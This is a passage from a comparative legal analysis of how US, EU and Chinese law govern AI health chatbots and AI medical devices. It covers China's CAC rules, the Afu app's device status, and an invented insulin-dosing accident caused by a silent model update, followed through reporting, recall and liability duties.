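| What officials examine | A service for the public | A product with a medical purpose |
| Typical test | Does the model refuse a forbidden request? | Does the product find the disease? |
| Compared with | Rules on acceptable content | A correct diagnosis or an accepted treatment |
| Evidence from patients | None required | Clinical trial or published studies, unless exempt |
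| After launch | Update keywords and test questions | Report harm, recall faulty versions |

The CAC has one advantage over the device regulators. Guangdong requires applicants to supply ten test accounts with the safety filters switched off, so officials can see how the model itself behaves. A European notified body assessing a device built on another company's model may never get such access. If the CAC invited doctors to write a few hundred questions about emergencies, doses and children and try them on those accounts, it could learn much more about a health app in a week than it could from 20 questions, though still much less than from a clinical trial.

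The industry has started writing something closer to a medical standard. In December 2025 the Internet Society of China published T/ISC 0096-2025, a voluntary group standard that sets technical requirements for AI agents that give health consultations.

### Labels, companions and campaigns

Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both with a visible notice for readers and with a hidden label in the file's metadata that lets platforms trace its origin. The CAC also requires apps to show the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Naming the model is useful, and patients using UpDoc can't find out from the FDA's documents which model it uses. But someone who sees an official number under medical advice could easily think the government has checked the advice.

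Newer rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin. The CAC's December 2025 draft applied to services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It required services to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide.

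Whether this includes Afu is debatable. An assistant that explains a cholesterol result isn't offering an emotional relationship. However, Ant markets Afu as a health companion, the app remembers past conversations and sends unprompted reminders, and its doctor agents imitate real people. Ant's plans now include mental health. If the rules do apply, they would give a suicidal user a protection that device law doesn't specify, but they wouldn't protect a user with chest pain.

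The CAC also runs periodic clean-up campaigns. When it announced its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it criticized filed products that answered medical questions without safety checks designed for medicine, and gave "AI prescribing" as an example of the result. This is the clearest sign that the CAC sees bad medical advice as partly its responsibility. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million illegal items, but those totals don't show how many involved health.

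The individual cases mostly concern paperwork. The filing guide describes a face-swapping app in Zhejiang that app stores removed because its owner had skipped the safety assessment, 92 websites and apps in Jiangsu that officials told to file, and three websites in Shanghai that switched their AI functions back on after being ordered to take them down. None involved a patient who got the wrong advice. A first offence usually brings a warning or an order to correct the problem, but the CAC can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension would be a powerful remedy against a dangerous health app, and the CAC could impose it without first proving that the app was a medical device.

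### Who decides that Afu is a device

The NMPA and its local counterparts make that decision. A company that is unsure can ask for a classification, and an NMPA centre publishes summaries of the answers. Officials can also investigate a product they believe is an unregistered device. The NMPA has not said publicly whether Afu, or any other general health chatbot, is a medical device.

Under the NMPA's 2021 test, which depends mainly on whether software analyses data from medical devices, different parts of Afu would get different answers.

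| Function | What Afu processes | Case for calling it a device |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about symptoms | The user's words | Weak |
| Explaining a photographed test report | Written results | Unclear |
| Looking at a rash by video | Pictures from an ordinary camera | Fairly strong, if the purpose is diagnosis |
| Planning blood sugar control from a linked meter | Readings from a medical device | Strong |
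| Booking and paying | Names and amounts | None |

The rash and glucose meter rows are important because Afu has moved steadily from text, which the test mostly leaves out, to pictures and sensor readings, which it can include. Ant could reply that it offers lifestyle advice and that a doctor is available for anything more serious. It could also point out that the 2021 test is based on a program's core function, and that Afu's is answering questions. This last argument might let a company hide a device inside an app that does dozens of things. American law avoids the problem by judging each function separately.

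Chinese advertising law also gives Ant a reason to avoid medical language, regardless of the NMPA's view. The law bans claims about treating disease in advertisements for anything other than medical services, drugs and devices. As long as Afu isn't a device, Ant can't advertise the app itself as a treatment, so "health suggestions" is the safer phrase.

The doctors behind the app face tighter limits than the software does. National rules from 2018 bar hospitals from diagnosing or treating a new complaint online. They may only follow up a common or chronic illness that a hospital has already diagnosed. A doctor who joins a video call about a new rash can give general advice but not a diagnosis. Afu's AI can ask twenty questions about the same rash and suggest what to do, because Ant describes the result as something other than a diagnosis. The health authorities could object to that description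 without waiting for the NMPA, since AI is not allowed to treat patients in a doctor's place.

No agency seems to have a duty to start the process. The CAC knows from its forms which services give medical information, but it doesn't ask for a device certificate or a ruling that the product isn't a device. In practice, it defers to the NMPA on healthcare. The NMPA mostly sees the products that companies bring to it, and Ant has little reason to bring one that might be placed in Class III. The CAC could fix this simply by sending the NMPA a list of every applicant that reports giving medical information.

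If the NMPA did act, a fine would be hard to calculate. The penalty for making or selling an unregistered Class II or III device is generally 15 to 30 times the value of the goods, and the app is free. An order to switch off the video function would matter more to Ant than a fine.

On 3 December 2026, Ant announced that an international version of Afu was available in Africa, 钛媒体 reports. The Interim Measures protect only the public in mainland China, so even the CAC's tests are not legally required for users in Africa. Each country's device regulator will have to decide how to classify Afu.

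## One faulty model update followed through three legal systems

Most of the duties described so far apply before anything goes wrong. The duties that follow an accident are easiest to compare by applying all three systems to the same accident, so this section uses an invented one.

In February 2027 a model provider replaces the language model behind its interface with a newer version without telling its customers. The new version is better at most tasks, but when it reads a long list of a patient's recent doses, it sometimes misses the latest one. An insulin-dosing assistant that runs on this model in ten hospitals begins to recommend a full dose for some patients who had one an hour earlier. On Monday 1 March a nurse gives one of these doses. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, and he survives with permanent brain damage. A doctor suspects the assistant the same day.

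The assistant has 510(k) clearance in the United States, a Class IIb certificate in the EU and a Class III registration in China. The hospitals bought it in January 2027. The model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, and its provider has signed the EU's code of practice.

### Who could notice

The provider knows that it changed the model, but it sees no patients, and no law in the three systems requires it to test an update on other companies' medical products. Each hospital sees too few patients to notice the problem. Suppose each ward normally averages three mild episodes of low blood sugar a week, and the update raises the average to four and a half. A ward that averages three will have five or more in almost one week in five by chance, so staff would have little reason to suspect a fault. If the device maker had the figures from all ten hospitals, it would see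 about 45 episodes in a week instead of 30, and chance alone would produce a total that high less than 1% of the time.

European law comes closest to requiring the device maker to look for such a fault. The MDR, as published on EUR-Lex, requires makers to have a system for "actively and systematically gathering" data on how their devices perform. They must also report any statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents over a baseline they set in advance, if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. Makers could catch the faulty update this way before anyone was badly hurt, but only if the wards reported their mild episodes, which the MDR doesn't require them to do.

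In China, the registrant (the device maker) must proactively collect reports of harm and keep studying the product's safety after sale, according to Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026), a guide by the law firm Global Law Office. American law relies more on complaints. A nurse's phone call about a strange dose counts as a complaint, and the maker has to assess whether it must report the event to the FDA. The FDA also asks makers of AI devices for a plan to monitor performance after sale, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes, but it does so in 2025 draft guidance, which is not binding.

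### Who must report, and by when

| Who reports | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | To the FDA within 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection | To the national authority within 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | To the national monitoring system within 7 days for a death and 20 for a serious injury; to provincial authorities within 12 hours for a cluster |
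| Hospital | Within 10 work days: a death to the FDA and the maker, a serious injury to the maker | No EU deadline, but national law may set one | Tells the maker promptly and reports to the system within the same 7 or 20 days |
| Device maker, under AI law | Nothing | From August 2028, only breaches of fundamental rights | Nothing |
| Model provider | Nothing | Nothing to device authorities; to the AI Office within 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, if the model poses a systemic risk | Nothing |

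The American deadlines run one after the other. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, and to the agency only if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The hospital in the example has until 15 March to tell the device maker, which then has until 14 April to tell the FDA, so the agency could lawfully first hear of the injury 44 days after it happened. If the maker realises at once that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, its deadline is 22 March. Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that has hurt nobody, such as one that causes a double dose the ward catches in time.

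The model provider is outside this reporting chain. The reporting rule in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* covers "a device that you market", and the provider markets a model rather than a device. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report certain critical incidents, but legislators wrote it for catastrophes, and an overlooked insulin dose would not qualify as a critical incident.

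In Europe the patient's brain damage is an unanticipated serious deterioration, so the maker must report it within 10 days of learning of it. Because nine other hospitals are still using the same software, the maker may also have to treat the fault as a serious public health threat and report it within two days. A maker that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. It may send an incomplete report first, which helps when the device is built on a rented model, because finding the cause could take weeks.

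The pending reform of the MDR would extend the 15-day limit to 30 days, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the longer limit would not apply to deaths, serious deterioration or threats to public health, so it wouldn't change the deadlines in this case.

EU law encourages hospitals to report but lets member states decide whether to require it, and some, including Germany, do. China's 2018 rules on monitoring adverse events are stricter with hospitals than either American or EU law. The hospital has to tell the device maker and also report the injury to the authorities by 21 March, so they don't depend on the maker to pass the news on. If several patients were hurt at around the same time, the hospital and the maker would both have to alert the provincial drug and health authorities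 within 12 hours.

The AI Act adds only a narrow reporting duty. Article 73 requires incident reports for high-risk AI, but under Article 73(10) makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Physical injuries are still reported under the MDR. This avoids duplicate reports, but it also means that the device maker doesn't have to tell the authorities responsible for AI about an injury. It would have to tell them if, for example, the assistant gave worse doses to patients of one ethnic group and this amounted to unlawful discrimination.

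Article 55 contains the only reporting duty in the table that falls on the model provider. The provider of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which start only when the provider learns that its model may have been involved. The device maker reports to a national device authority, and the MDR doesn't require anyone to forward that report to the AI Office or the provider. Companies that signed the code have agreed to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and to give their customers a way to report them. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a single person, so although the provider might argue that Article 55 doesn't cover one overdose because a single overdose isn't a systemic risk, that argument seems weak.

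### What American reports reveal about AI devices

These deadlines matter only if the reports help someone find the fault. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, tested this on the FDA's public database of adverse events and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance. A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 reports and a home glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but by its own counts the top four product types account for 82%. Either way, most of the devices had few reports or none.

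The reports often lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

A missing date would be especially harmful in a case like the insulin assistant's, because the date could be the only clue that the injuries began after the update.

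The categories were unreliable too. The database had two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but nothing in either report suggested that the device was to blame. One injury followed a false negative from heart-scan software, an error the company traced to its own analyst. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the staff, a failure that could kill someone if it happened again. The number of reports therefore indicates little about how dangerous a device is, especially since nobody records how often people use it.

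Babic and colleagues argue that the system also misses faults that show up only across many patients. If a program gives 100 patients an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have, its estimates are too high, but no single patient's result proves it. Likewise, no single mild episode of low blood sugar on the ten wards proves that the insulin assistant is at fault. Babic and colleagues recommend that makers report every three months on significant changes to their training data or the conditions of use. The maker of the insulin assistant could report a new model under such a rule only if it knew about the change.

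Other studies of the same database had similar findings. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 25.2% possibly related to AI, while 34.5% had too little information to tell. *From model failure to system harm* concludes that reports show AI devices can be involved in real harm, but not how often. It also cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so changes after clearance are not unusual.

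*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had recalls, both lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer on average, since many of them only flag a scan for a radiologist. The rates may also be low because users don't recognise AI errors or ignore a tool that works badly, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

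Recalls tend to come late. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, half of them more than 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no warning in the FDA's database of reports or in safety notices from 18 European countries, though they matched records by company and product name and may have missed some.

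Ren and colleagues also found that 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one, though the link was weak after they adjusted for other differences between the devices. Problems with how people used a device were among the strongest predictors of a recall. If a nurse trusts a wrong dose from the model, the incident could easily be recorded as a use problem even though the model made the mistake.

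### Who can order a fix

In practice the device maker acts first. It can switch the assistant off, or return to the old model if the provider still runs it. Under American law either step would probably be a recall, a term that covers corrections as well as returns. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* points out that users don't necessarily have to stop using a recalled device. The maker has to tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting a correction that reduces a risk to health. If the maker does nothing and serious harm is reasonably likely, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and to warn users, and then, after offering a hearing, order a recall.

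A European maker must tell the national authority before it starts a correction, unless the matter is urgent. It must also send users a notice that explains the fault "without understating the level of risk". The authority can intervene in the maker's investigation or open its own. If the risk is unacceptable, the authority can require a correction, restrict sales or order a recall.

According to Chambers, a Chinese registrant that finds a defect must immediately stop production, tell hospitals and patients to stop using the device, recall it and inform the authorities. Special rules for medical software also require the company to have procedures for analysing defects and to record how it responded to an emergency. The authorities can suspend the device's use themselves if they have evidence that it may harm people.

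None of these powers is designed to make the model provider restore the old version. The FDA doesn't generally treat foundation models as devices. The EU's AI Office can act against the provider, but only if there is a breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk, and changing a model without notice is not in itself a breach. Chinese inspectors might be able to inspect the provider as an outside supplier, but an inspection wouldn't restore the old version.

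The investigation has a similar weakness. Under the MDR, a maker must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, but the provider has no such duty. By the time an investigator asks to see the February version, the provider may have replaced it, in which case nobody could reproduce the dose.

Other medical products may also use the faulty model. If a drug-interaction checker and a discharge-letter tool also start overlooking doses in the same week, regulators could receive three reports from three companies about what look like unrelated faults. The MDR requires the European Commission to monitor incident data for patterns, but the Commission could find this one only if the reports named the model. A maker that discovers the cause must warn users of its own device but does not have to warn the model provider's other customers.

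### Who pays the patient

An American patient would sue under state law, probably naming both the hospital and the device maker. The hospital would be liable for negligence if, for instance, a careful nurse would have seen the earlier dose on the chart. The maker could be liable for a defective design, such as an assistant that never checks its recommendation against the last dose.

Federal law sometimes pre-empts, or blocks, claims against device makers. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 prohibit states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to federal ones, and a court's finding that a design was unsafe can count as such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this protects makers of devices with premarket approval, because the FDA has reviewed the safety of that design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let a patient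 sue over a device with 510(k) clearance, which the FDA had found only to be equivalent to an older device.

The patient in the example can therefore sue. If the assistant had gone through the stricter review, he would generally have to show that the maker broke a federal requirement. The update might help him show this, because the FDA would have approved a product containing a different model. The law is less settled on how far pre-emption protects makers of devices that went through de novo classification.

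The model provider would be harder to hold liable. American courts generally hold a component's supplier liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. The provider would argue that it sold a general model and that a dosing product needed its own safety checks. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Google as the alleged supplier of a component in Character.AI's chatbot. The case settled before any court decided whether Google was liable.

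Europe's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives the patient a clearer basis for a claim against the model provider. The January purchase matters because the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An assistant sold earlier would normally remain under the 1985 directive, which didn't expressly mention software. The new directive covers software whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. A patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

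If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide the cost. Terms of service can't exclude or limit his claim. Being able to claim from either company could decide whether he gets paid. The MDR requires device makers to have sufficient financial cover, but a start-up's insurance might not be enough for several brain injuries.

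The device maker can't defend itself by arguing that the assistant was safe when sold if the defect came from a software update within the maker's control. That includes another company's update that the maker authorised or consented to. If the maker accepted terms that let the provider change the model at any time, a court would probably find consent. If the contract promised a fixed version and the provider broke that promise, the maker has a much better defence. The directive also ties a component maker's liability to the device maker's control, so the provider might argue that its own breach frees it from liability. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, but none has yet ruled on it.

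The provider's best defence is that the fault lay in the assistant's design. The directive excuses a component's manufacturer if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions its maker gave. The device maker could have programmed a simple check that blocked a second dose within four hours. The patient would reply that a model that silently drops an entry from a list is defective for almost any use, and that the provider knew medical companies were among its customers. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might hold both companies liable.

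The directive also helps with the missing evidence. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds about the model, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely to be right. A patient with a plausible case may therefore get more information from the model provider than the device authority can.

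In China, a hospital that has compensated the patient can recover the money from the device maker. But the Product Quality Law has long excused a producer that can prove the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A device maker could raise this defence if it sold an assistant in January and the underlying model changed in February. A court might hold that each new version counts as newly put into circulation. Otherwise, the maker would have a defence that the European directive mostly rules out. It is also unsettled whether a rented model counts as a product, so a claim against its provider would be uncertain.

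| What the model provider owes | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the device maker | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
| Testing the update for dosing errors | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A report to the device regulator | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A report to an AI regulator | Nothing for this injury | A report to the AI Office, if the model poses a systemic risk | Nothing for this injury |
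| Restoring the old version | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Nothing, unless a contract requires it |
| Compensation for the patient | Possible under state law | Owed if a defect in the model made the assistant defective | Uncertain |

From August 2028, the written agreement that the AI Act requires between device makers and their suppliers could fill the first and fifth rows for Europe, if the Act still fully applies to medical devices by then.

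### If the product is a consumer chatbot

Now suppose the patient is at home and asks the provider's own chatbot how much insulin to take. The chatbot fails to account for the dose he mentioned earlier in the conversation, and he injects a second one. The provider built the whole product, so it can't blame a device maker. But unless the chatbot is a medical device, the deadlines for device makers don't apply, and no hospital was using it. An emergency doctor who later treats him may never learn that he followed a chatbot's advice.

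In the United States, the provider would not have to report to the FDA, and the agency could not order a recall. State attorneys general could sue over misleading safety claims, and the man could sue for his injury. Pre-emption under device law wouldn't protect the provider, since the FDA never approved the product. But the provider could still point to its disclaimer and to the man's choice to inject the dose himself. If the FDA decided that the chatbot had a device function, the provider would immediately have all of a device maker's duties for that function.

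The European provider would still have to report the injury to the AI Office if it learned of it. It stores the conversation on its servers but may not know what the man did after he closed the app. The Product Liability Directive would apply to the provider as the maker of the finished product, so the argument about components would not arise.

In China, the CAC's rules require the provider to run a complaints channel and respond to complaints, but not to pass them on to the device regulator. The CAC has no equivalent of the 20-day injury report, so it would probably hear about the overdose from the man's family or the press.

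### If the hospital built the assistant

A hospital could also have built the dosing assistant itself. If it runs downloaded weights, it can test a new version before installing it. If it rents the model, the February update arrives as in the original example, but there is no device maker to collect figures from ten wards.

The MDR's reporting deadlines cover manufacturers of devices "made available on the Union market". An in-house device isn't on the market, so national law determines whether the hospital has to report to an authority. The AI Act wouldn't normally add a reporting duty, because MDCG doesn't count in-house devices as high-risk. The hospital could still owe compensation even if it wasn't negligent, because the Product Liability Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. The provider of the rented model could be liable alongside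 the hospital. A developer that shared free, open-source software outside any commercial activity would be exempt.

If a Chinese hospital's AI assistant analyses readings from a glucose sensor, the assistant is probably an unregistered Class III device. The hospital would have to admit this to report the injury as a device event, so it has a reason to blame the insulin or the nurse. General rules on medical accidents may still require the hospital to inform the local health authority, but it could do so without disclosing that a model was involved.

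Under American rules, a hospital must report a serious injury to the device's manufacturer, which in this case is the hospital itself. If the FDA treats the hospital as a manufacturer, the hospital has 30 days to report the injury to the agency. If the hospital instead falls under the exemption for practitioners who make devices for their own patients, it doesn't have to send that report to anyone else. The FDA might not hear about the injury until the hospital's annual summary of deaths and serious injuries, which is due on 1 January 2028.
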